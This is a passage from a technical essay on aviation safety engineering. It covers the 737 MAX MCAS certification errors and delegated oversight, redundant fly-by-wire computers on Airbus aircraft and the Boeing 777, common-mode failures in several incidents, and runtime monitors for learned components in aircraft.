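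| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The class also sets how rigorously the developer must build and check the system. The FAA prohibits single failures that are catastrophic, so the boundary below "catastrophic" is the most important one for redundancy. A system whose failure is only "major" can depend on one sensor if that sensor is reliable enough.

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It explained to the NTSB that pilots would notice the stabiliser's control wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column becoming heavy. They could then hold the aircraft level with the column or correct the stabiliser with their switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which included the cutout switches. The pilots were therefore part of the safety system,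 and one sensor was enough only if they reacted in time.

The figure for that reaction time was four seconds, one to recognise the failure and three to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traced it to guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and how to respond. The three-second part dated back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel found no studies supporting either part, and a NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer times.

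MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took four seconds to respond and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly noted the result in internal documents but did not report it to the FAA, though no rule required it to. The test took place before the 2016 redesign, so it does not show how the final version would have behaved, but it was a reason to doubt that pilots would respond within four seconds.

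Boeing classed the same failure as "hazardous" in more extreme parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷, it multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance of being in those conditions, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would be enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The multiplication also treats the two events as independent, although an unwanted MCAS activation could push an aircraft out of normal flight.

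### How the tests missed the problem

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would have caused this. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but did not experience the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings. In both accidents, the crews had to find the one urgent problem amid all of these warnings.

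Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It covered what Boeing considered the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had rated this combination as catastrophic before adding MCAS, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis afterwards. But MCAS had made a single false reading, which was much more likely, far more dangerous. Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully correct the stabiliser after each activation, so it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

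The written safety assessment covered only an early version of the MCAS software requirements, which had no low-speed values. Two more versions followed before certification, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of either. According to the NTSB, though, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator after the 2016 change, and the hazard classification stayed the same. The reassessment relied on the same assumptions about pilots as the original assessment.

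### Where an independent check could have helped

The panel could not establish whether Boeing had a safety group separate from its designers. Each team designed its own system and assessed its safety, and Boeing's test pilots often validated the key decisions. But organisational independence alone might not have been enough. An outside reviewer who applied the FAA's guidance would have accepted the four-second figure, because Boeing had taken it from that guidance. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. In the draft, the FAA noted gaps in the information it had received, but identified no "noncompliances".

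To expose the error, a reviewer needed evidence from a different source:

| Step in the argument | What Boeing relied on | An independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots respond within four seconds | Guidance for test flights | Airline pilots with no warning of the failure |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser | Simulator tests without a sensor fault | The same tests with the fault and all its alarms |
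| Repeated activations are no worse than one | Full correction by the pilots each time | Tests in which pilots correct only partly |
| One sensor is enough | The "major" classification | The second sensor, already on the aircraft |

None of these checks needed new technology. The aircraft was already supposed to have an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots. A working alert would have drawn pilots' attention to the sensors, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

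In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his corrections, employees again discussed the effect of a faulty reading. One replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately", which was wrong. Participants in a review meeting a week later discussed false readings and decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the condition with familiar techniques. So the participants had considered the failure that caused both crashes, and had dismissed it because of the same assumption about pilots.

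### Delegated certification

The engineer who asked the question in 2015 also worked on the FAA's behalf. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private parties, and it had delegated much of this work to Boeing under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, judged whether the company's designs met the FAA's rules. In IEEE's classification, this arrangement is closest to internal verification.

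By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the other and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing as well. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation, compared with 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five aircraft families. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that some had limited experience of the key technical issues. They also had poor information. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left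 out the detailed assumptions and came too late to influence the design.

Some of this was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the Boeing employee who made the request knew about it.

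Authorised representatives were also under pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee concluded that delegation created inherent conflicts of interest and that the FAA had been subject to regulatory capture, meaning it served the industry it was supposed to regulate. These were the conclusions of one party's staff, but much of the evidence came from Boeing's own emails and records.

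The international panel was more favourable to delegation. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers have specialists whom a regulator would struggle to hire in sufficient numbers. The system had also coincided with an excellent safety record, including only one passenger death on a US airline in more than ten years. The panel said that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if there is enough oversight. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently, and believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems plausible if FAA engineers had asked for a test with a faulty sensor, but less so if they had only checked Boeing's work against the existing guidance.

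### How Boeing and the FAA replied

After the accidents, Boeing maintained that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure (Koenig and Krisher, *Safety board*, Associated Press, 2019). The Lion Air crew of 28 October had done so, but with the help of a third pilot. Boeing also said that it had told the FAA many times about the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. This is compatible with the investigators' findings that some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but that the information was too scattered for anyone to see its implications.

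The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to account for every alarm that might accompany a failure whenever they assumed that pilots would respond promptly. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The recommendations covered more than MCAS because the same guidance had applied to other aircraft.

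By the time the House report appeared in September 2020, Boeing was acknowledging mistakes. The Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* quotes the company as saying it had "learned many hard lessons" and that the revised design had undergone more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing. The FAA said it would work with lawmakers on the improvements the report identified.

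### The repair and the 2020 law

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and a large disagreement disables it for the rest of the flight. It can activate only once each time the angle becomes high, and its stabiliser movement is limited so that pilots can still hold the nose up by pulling back on the column. The aircraft's two flight control computers also check each other's stabiliser commands. Pilots must train in a simulator before flying the aircraft, a requirement Boeing had originally worked to avoid.

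Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. This is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A function that must keep working needs a third source, so that the computers can outvote a faulty one. Comparing sensors also does not protect against a common-cause failure, such as ice jamming both at similar angles.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the people who do delegated work, and makes it an offence for managers to interfere with them. The provision most relevant to MCAS bars the FAA from delegating the approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the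 underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

This addresses the central error directly, but the law defines critical features largely as those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A manufacturer that underestimates a hazard could still keep a feature out of this category, unless the FAA questions the classification.

Delegation has continued under the new rules. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to protect employees better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and layoffs. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, until mid-2028. That September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, at first alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX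 in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a newly built aircraft matches its approved design, so they could not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, which was part of that design.

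## Airbus and Boeing 777 flight computers that check each other

MCAS moved one control surface in a limited set of conditions, whereas the computers in a fly-by-wire aircraft control nearly all the surfaces for the whole flight. They turn electrical signals from the pilot's stick or column into commands for the actuators that move the surfaces. A false command to the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, could break the aircraft apart. Losing every computer could be just as bad. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris use "safety" for preventing false commands and "availability" for keeping the system working. These requirements conflict, because a computer that shuts down at the first sign of trouble rarely gives a false command but is often unavailable when the pilot needs it.

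The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Boeing's first was the 777, which entered service in 1995. Both manufacturers fitted several computers that check each other, but they arranged the checks differently.

### The Airbus command and monitor channels

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe each of them as two computers placed side by side. Each half, or channel, has its own processor, memory, power supply and program. The command channel drives the actuators, while the monitor channel works out the same commands for itself. A fault then leads to the following steps:

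1. The computer compares the results of the two channels. It also compares the actual position of the control surface with the position the monitor calculated.
2. If the difference stays above a threshold for long enough, the channel that detected it cuts the computer's links to the outside.
3. The next computer in a fixed order of priority takes over almost at once, because all five are already running.
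4. If too few sensors still agree to support the full control laws, the computers fall back on a direct law, which moves each surface in proportion to the stick.

Two healthy channels never agree exactly, partly because they are not synchronised, so a monitor with too low a threshold or too short a delay will shut down a healthy computer. If the threshold is too high or the delay too long, the monitor will miss real errors. Airbus's engineers therefore assess how errors too small or too brief to detect would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure. A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing until the command channel fails too, so each computer tests itself at least once a day.

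Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around one type of microprocessor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around another, from a different functional specification. The aircraft carries four separate programs, although one could have done the job. The command and monitor programs differ to prevent a runaway surface, and the ELAC and SEC programs differ to stop one error from shutting down every computer. Airbus has kept this principle in later aircraft. On the A380, according to *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), an automatic tool generates the command programs and people write the monitor programs.

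### The 777's nine lanes

The 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processors called lanes. Four simpler, mostly analogue units connect these computers to the pilots' controls and the actuators. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes two rounds of comparison.

The first happens inside each computer. All three lanes calculate the same control laws, but only the master lane transmits. If one lane produces a wrong result, the other two mark it as failed, and the computer keeps running without it.

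In the second round, each of the three computers receives the commands that the other two calculated and selects the middle value of the three. If they calculate elevator angles of 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees (invented figures), all three send 2.1 to the actuators. The average would have been 4.4 degrees, because a single wild value can shift an average much more than a middle value. The computers treat important sensors in the same way. If one of three radio altimeters fails, the computers keep comparing the other two and discard both if their readings differ by more than a set amount.

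If failures prevent normal operation, the computers drop some functions, such as protection against stalls. As a last resort, the actuator units bypass the primary computers and respond directly to the pilot's commands. An airline may fly passengers for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of action, provided they are in different computers, but for only one day with a whole computer out of action.

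The nine lanes that Bartley calls identical do the same calculations, but not all on the same type of processor. Papers by Y. C. Yeh, a Boeing flight controls engineer, say that each lane in a computer has a processor from a different maker: Intel, Motorola or AMD (cited in Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, 2023). Boeing required that the probability of these computers failing in a way that could prevent a safe landing be no more than 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

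### Why Boeing gave up separately written software

Boeing had tried to go further on the 7J7, a 1980s airliner that it never built but whose flight controls led to those of the 777. It planned to have separate teams write the software from the same requirements. Yeh reported that the teams had to ask so many questions about what the requirements meant that their independence was "irreparably compromised". The answers led the teams to interpret the requirements in the same way.

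Boeing could hardly have avoided this. If it had refused to answer the teams' questions, each team would have had to guess, and healthy versions might then have disagreed in flight. Refusing would not have guaranteed independence either, because the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not discuss their work and still wrote programs that failed together.

Boeing used a single programming language, Ada, for the 777 and relied on the three processors and their compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, for dissimilarity. Accounts differ on how much else varied. Ashmore and colleagues say that different teams developed the software for each lane. In *Ada / Boeing 777*, Garlington (1996), an engineer writing from memory, thought that all three lanes ran the same source code. On either account, most of the dissimilarity lies in the hardware and compilers.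 That protects against a flaw such as the one in Intel's early Pentium chips, which got some divisions wrong, but not against a mistake in the requirements, because all nine lanes would implement it.

### What the standards demand

DO-178C asks for more independent checking as the consequences of failure grow. The usual count of objectives is:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | To be met with independence |
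|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Some published counts of the last column are three lower at every level. Software that cannot affect safety is level E and has no objectives. Level B has almost as many objectives as level A, but 12 fewer of them need independence. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer checks it, or when a tool does an equivalent job. The checker can be a colleague in the same company, so this is a weak form of organisational independence.

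ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing whole aircraft systems, assigns each function a development assurance level, also from A to E, which sets how rigorously the developer must work. A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs level A. But if two independent parts must both go wrong to cause the catastrophe, the developer can bring one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. For a hazardous failure, the options are one part at B and the other at D or above, or both at C. Neither part may fall below the level that its own failure would require.

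To claim this reduction, the developer must show, as rigorously as the original level requires, that the parts are independent in their requirements, their development or both, depending on what it wants to reduce. Ashmore and colleagues report that, according to DO-178C, dissimilarity between programs usually cannot be measured, and the programs still share any errors made before they diverge. A developer who writes two level B programs therefore gives up some independent checking of each and relies instead on a difference between them that it can argue for but usually cannot measure.

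Briere and colleagues describe Airbus's dissimilar software as an additional precaution that did not reduce the effort spent on the quality of each program. Traverse (2003) likewise lists level A for the flight control system and its computers, along with two dissimilar types of computer.

### Common-mode analysis

Safety engineers use a fault tree to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. Where two failures must both occur, the tree joins them with an AND gate, and the engineers multiply their probabilities. In common-mode analysis, an analyst reviews these gates for anything that could make both failures happen together. The analyst checks a list of shared features, such as requirements, software, component types, manufacturing batches, power, cooling, location and maintenance. For each one, the analyst must either explain why it cannot make both parts fail or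 have the design changed.

The two ELACs on an A320 could fail from a shared cause, because they are the same model, run the same software and depend on a supply of cooling air. If each failed once in 10,000 flight hours (an invented figure), multiplying the rates would give a joint failure once in 100 million hours, but that calculation assumes the failures are independent. Airbus addressed the reliance on cooling air by requiring the computers to keep working without ventilation. Their independence then depended on every ELAC meeting that requirement.

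One batch of ELACs contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range. When the air conditioning failed on an A320 before the end of 1992, both ELACs stopped. The SECs, which had different hardware from a different supplier, took over and kept the aircraft under control. Ashmore and colleagues count this as the only such case in the type's first 1.5 million flight hours. The analysis had covered this hazard, but its conclusion was correct only for the design, not for the parts actually fitted.

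### Two frozen sensors outvote a good one

The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors. Three would have been enough to identify the faulty sensor in either MAX crash, but on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, two of the three failed in the same way.

On 27 November 2008, a crew flew the aircraft from Perpignan, France, to check its systems before its planned return from lease to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers preparing to paint it had rinsed it with water without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that water had entered two of the three sensors and frozen during the flight, jamming them at almost the same angle while the third kept working.

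The computers compared the three readings, found that two agreed and rejected the third. Majority voting works well if sensors fail one at a time and in unrelated ways. But a single maintenance job had disabled two sensors, and because both had frozen in similar conditions, they agreed as closely as working sensors would. The separate command and monitor programs did not help because both used the same three readings and the same majority rule.

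The crew then decided to demonstrate the A320's stall protection at about 3,000 feet, much lower than the test required. As the aircraft slowed, they waited for the protection to activate, but it could not because the computers still registered a low angle of attack. The stall warning did sound, apparently triggered by the third sensor's reading. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the control system dropped to the direct law, the automatic trim stopped working and the stabiliser stayed in that position. The crew applied full power, the nose rose steeply and they lost control. All seven people on board died.

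The BEA listed the improvised low-altitude test first among the causes, so the voting was only part of the failure. On an ordinary flight, the frozen sensors might have done no harm. But the crew were relying on the protection, and they had no indication on board that two of its three sensors had been stuck at the same reading since the climb.

### A spike that passed the filter

Seven weeks earlier, on 7 October 2008, false data from a single faulty unit had got past the cross-checks on a larger Airbus. Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values in short bursts. According to an early statement by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reproduced in Cousot (2009), the first fault disconnected the autopilot. But the flight control computers remained active, because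 they can still move the control surfaces to prevent a stall when a pilot is flying by hand.

The ATSB's final report of 2011 explains how the false data got through. The primary flight computers received three values for the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. They guarded against errors as follows:

1. If the first or second value differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored the current readings and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
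2. If a value remained wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, after 1.2 seconds, they went back to using the current average.

This method could handle one short spike or a permanent fault, but not two short spikes if the second was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, because the computers then accepted it as a good reading. On Qantas 72, the false value was about 50 degrees and the true one about 2, giving an average of roughly 26. The computers responded as if the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down hard. They did this again less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

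The two good units had agreed throughout, so selecting the middle value, as the 777 does between its computers, would have discarded the spike. The primary computers' command and monitor channels had different code, but Airbus had produced both from the same specification. Briere and colleagues report that for the A340, the A330's sister aircraft, engineers draw the control laws in a graphic language and two different translators turn the drawings into the two programs. This guards against an error in one translator but not against an error in the drawings, which is where the gap in the filter was.

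The ATSB knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so a million hours of realistic testing would probably not have revealed the flaw. Someone who deliberately tried pairs of spikes at different intervals could have found it quickly, but would first have needed to imagine a unit failing in that way. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm, but the ATSB never established why the unit produced the spikes.

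### Faults upstream and over-strict monitors

The 777 had its own failure of this kind in 2005, when a Malaysia Airlines aircraft climbing out of Perth pitched up without warning and gained about 3,000 feet. Johnson and Holloway (2007), in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine the ATSB's finding that a software error had allowed data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty back into use. That accelerometer was inside the single unit that supplies the 777's main air and motion data. The unit has spare sensors and had kept working after the accelerometer failed four years earlier, so the airline did not need to replace it. When a second accelerometer failed, the software started using data from the first again. The processors downstream could compare their calculations with each other, but this did not reveal the error because they had all received the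 same wrong acceleration data.

Monitors can also cause a common failure by being too strict. When a China Airlines A330 touched down in Taipei on 14 June 2020, its three primary flight computers failed at almost the same time, and it lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked hard and stopped it about 30 feet from the end of the runway. Taiwan's investigators found that the command and monitor channels had drifted out of sync, so at touchdown they calculated different rudder commands from the same pedal movements. The difference crossed the threshold and the first computer shut down. The second took over in the same conditions and shut down too, and then so did the third. Aircraft using this software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this happening.

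According to an FAA order, a new standard of the A350's primary flight computers contained incorrect instructions that led both elevator actuators to be treated as faulty. Both cases concern availability, the side of the compromise that extra monitoring makes worse.

### The 2025 action on the A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* states that the airline reported a fault in the second elevator aileron computer (ELAC) and replaced it. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the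 other, according to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told airlines that one model of the computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software standard L104. High-energy particles can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA ordered airlines to fit a serviceable ELAC. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) states that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure.

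About 6,000 aircraft needed the work. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had offered L104 as a new improvement the year before. Most aircraft had to return to the previous standard, L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that this took a few hours at most, but that some older aircraft needed new hardware. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

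A separate monitor should catch a corrupted bit in one channel, and the handover suggests that something did catch it. The monitor needs time to confirm a disagreement, so a small movement beforehand would be normal. Investigators have not explained publicly whether this delay accounts for an upset large enough to injure people. The NTSB names the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor.

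Software can protect its own data against such changes. Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, recalls keeping three copies of critical data on the A380's landing gear system, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could find and repair a damaged copy. Another contributor to the same discussion suggested that L104 might respond to some condition that L103+ did not check for, and that corrupted data could trigger this response by mistake. The contributor was guessing and remained puzzled. If the guess is right, engineers introduced the weakness while improving a computer that had been in service for decades, and the same update put it into both ELACs on thousands of aircraft.

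### No agreed protection against common software failures

Ashmore and colleagues at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, surveyed the research, the standards and the A320 and 777 programmes. They found "no preferred way" of protecting against shared software failures, and no established way to assess a design's protection against them. Aviation standards include instructions to look for such failures but little detail on how to prevent them. Nuclear regulators give fuller guidance but acknowledge that the choice of methods still rests on engineering judgement. Neither Airbus nor Boeing made a specific claim about how much protection dissimilarity provided.

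Regulators and engineers also disagree about the value of separate teams. Daniels and Tudor say EASA advocates dissimilar software from independent teams because it believes this will prevent common failures. Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two aircraft programmes that developers cannot rely on independent teams to do so. The A320's cooling failure gives EASA's view some support, since a dissimilar computer saved the situation, but the fault was in the hardware. None of the flight incidents above shows separately written software catching a mistake in a shared specification.

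Ashmore and colleagues recommend combining several defences and suggest which to use against each kind of fault. They expect varying the input data and the design to work best against failures that depend on a particular sequence of events, as on Qantas 72. They expect either to help only moderately when every computer produces a wrong output and none detects it, as on 888T. For those faults, they put more weight on extensive, imaginative testing by people who know both the aircraft and the software. They stress that these ratings are subjective.

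## Learned functions in aircraft and the monitors built to check them

The flight computers of the A320 and the 777 follow control laws that engineers wrote down and could review, though reviewers sometimes missed mistakes. A learned component has no written rules to review. In vision-based landing, for example, a camera films the ground ahead, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images finds the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears.

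Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to a safety case for such a system. In the dependability approach, developers place little or no trust in the learned component and rely on conventional parts to keep the system safe when that component fails. In the trustworthiness approach, they try to assure the learned component itself through its training data, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the dependability approach, but they expect many systems to need some of both.

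### The Simplex pattern

The dependability approach often takes the form of Simplex, a design that engineers developed in the 1990s so that they could try new control software on a running system without endangering it. Simplex combines a complex controller, a monitor, and a fallback controller simple enough to assure by conventional means. In a landing system it could work like this:

1. The learned landing function proposes an action, such as continuing the descent or turning slightly left.
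2. The monitor checks that the action is safe and that the fallback could still rescue the aircraft afterwards.
3. If the action passes both checks, the aircraft carries it out. Otherwise the fallback takes control and flies a go-around, which means that it stops the descent and climbs away.

The monitor must trigger the fallback early enough for it to work. A descending aircraft keeps sinking for a few seconds after a go-around begins, so a monitor that triggered one only when the aircraft was dangerously low would be too late.

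Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, issued a standard for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard lets developers use a complex function that they cannot fully assure, as long as an assured monitor can detect when the function is about to take the aircraft outside safe limits and an assured recovery function can take over. In principle, they can then retrain or replace the learned component without redoing the safety case. But the monitor and recovery function add complexity and can cause failures of their own, as the over-strict monitors did on the China Airlines A330.

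### Monitors that need no machine learning

How much engineers can trust a monitor depends largely on how it gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a geofence, a boundary drawn around part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither needs machine learning, so engineers can assure both in the usual way, however badly the learned controller behaves. Sometimes developers can change the system's job to make such a monitor possible. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track does not need to recognise the pedestrians and cars it would meet on a shared road.

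During a landing, a conventional monitor can use navigation data to check that the aircraft is on a reasonable path towards an airport, but it cannot detect whether the network has mistaken a taxiway for the runway. Comparing the camera's result with satellite navigation would catch many such errors. However, if satellite navigation were accurate and available enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft could land without the camera. The camera is most useful when the satellite signal is missing or jammed, and this monitor would not work in those conditions.

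A second neural network could check the first without satellite navigation, but then the monitor's own perception would also be learned. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "unassuredly guarded". Engineers might prove that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but the proof doesn't help if the monitor's perception is wrong. The same problem affects self-driving cars whose monitor shares the main system's world model.

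In their view, giving the monitor its own separately trained perception adds little by itself, because the monitor's perception could be the one that is wrong. Combining both networks' results into a single world model provides some assurance, but it is weak because both networks may fail on scenes that are hard to interpret.

They therefore recommend keeping a conventional backup underneath the learned layers. Nuclear plants are already layered in this way. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, but the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. In an aircraft, a learned monitor could similarly correct a poor approach early, so the conventional monitor would seldom have to order a go-around.

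### A safety filter on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a conventional monitor on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. AI software can fly this aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and deliberately tried to break the limits.

Their system, called Guardrails, does not switch abruptly from one controller to another. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. From this prediction it calculates h, roughly the smallest margin that would remain before the aircraft broke a limit. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

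command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Far from any limit, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. As h falls to zero, λ rises to one and the fallback takes over completely. The constant β determines how close to the limit this transition happens.

In September 2024 the team completed 14 tests over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The limits included a geofence, an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, and a load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or left the altitude range, but it exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because Guardrails limited only the commanded load, on the assumption that the aircraft would not overshoot it. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down.

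The flights are good evidence that a monitor can restrain an uncooperative controller without knowing how that controller makes decisions, but 14 tests provide little evidence about rare failures. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point flying in still air at zero angle of attack. Guardrails enforces only the limits that engineers specify. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Singletary runs a company that develops safety software for robots, so the evaluation was not organisationally independent, although the US Air Force Test Pilot School took part.

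### A simple channel that may be perfect

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed why engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two programs. If one program is very simple, there may be another way to justify multiplying, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) set out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They considered a system with a complex channel, A, and a simple channel, B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. In a landing system, A would be the learned landing function and B the monitor with its fallback.

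Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, such as one approach to a runway. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could make it fail in service. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection does not depend on the demand. B either had a fault when its engineers finished it or did not, and a hard approach in fog cannot change that. Failures do depend on the demand, so two programs tend to fail together on hard inputs. The result is an upper bound because it pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

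In a hypothetical example, the learned function makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor and fallback are imperfect. The system then fails on at most one approach in 100,000. If tests instead showed that the monitor fails on 1% of approaches, the same conclusion would not follow, because the learned function might fail on those same approaches.

The simple product assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice an assessor has only opinions about them, and the opinions may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what a safe landing requires, for example, the learned function is probably worse than it looks and the monitor is more likely to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the assessor set aside a probability C for problems that would undermine both channels, and assume that in those cases the system always fails. If the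 remaining doubts about the two channels are independent, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the cases without a shared problem. If C is one in 10,000, the bound in the landing example rises from one failure in 100,000 approaches to about one in 9,000. Nearly all of that comes from C, so making the monitor simpler or proving more about its code would hardly improve the result.

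"Perfect" must also mean that the channel never fails in service, so a monitor that correctly enforces the wrong limit does not qualify. A monitor that never misses a danger can still cause harm by intervening unnecessarily, as the stall protection did on Qantas flight 72. Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to cover unnecessary interventions, which need a separate probability.

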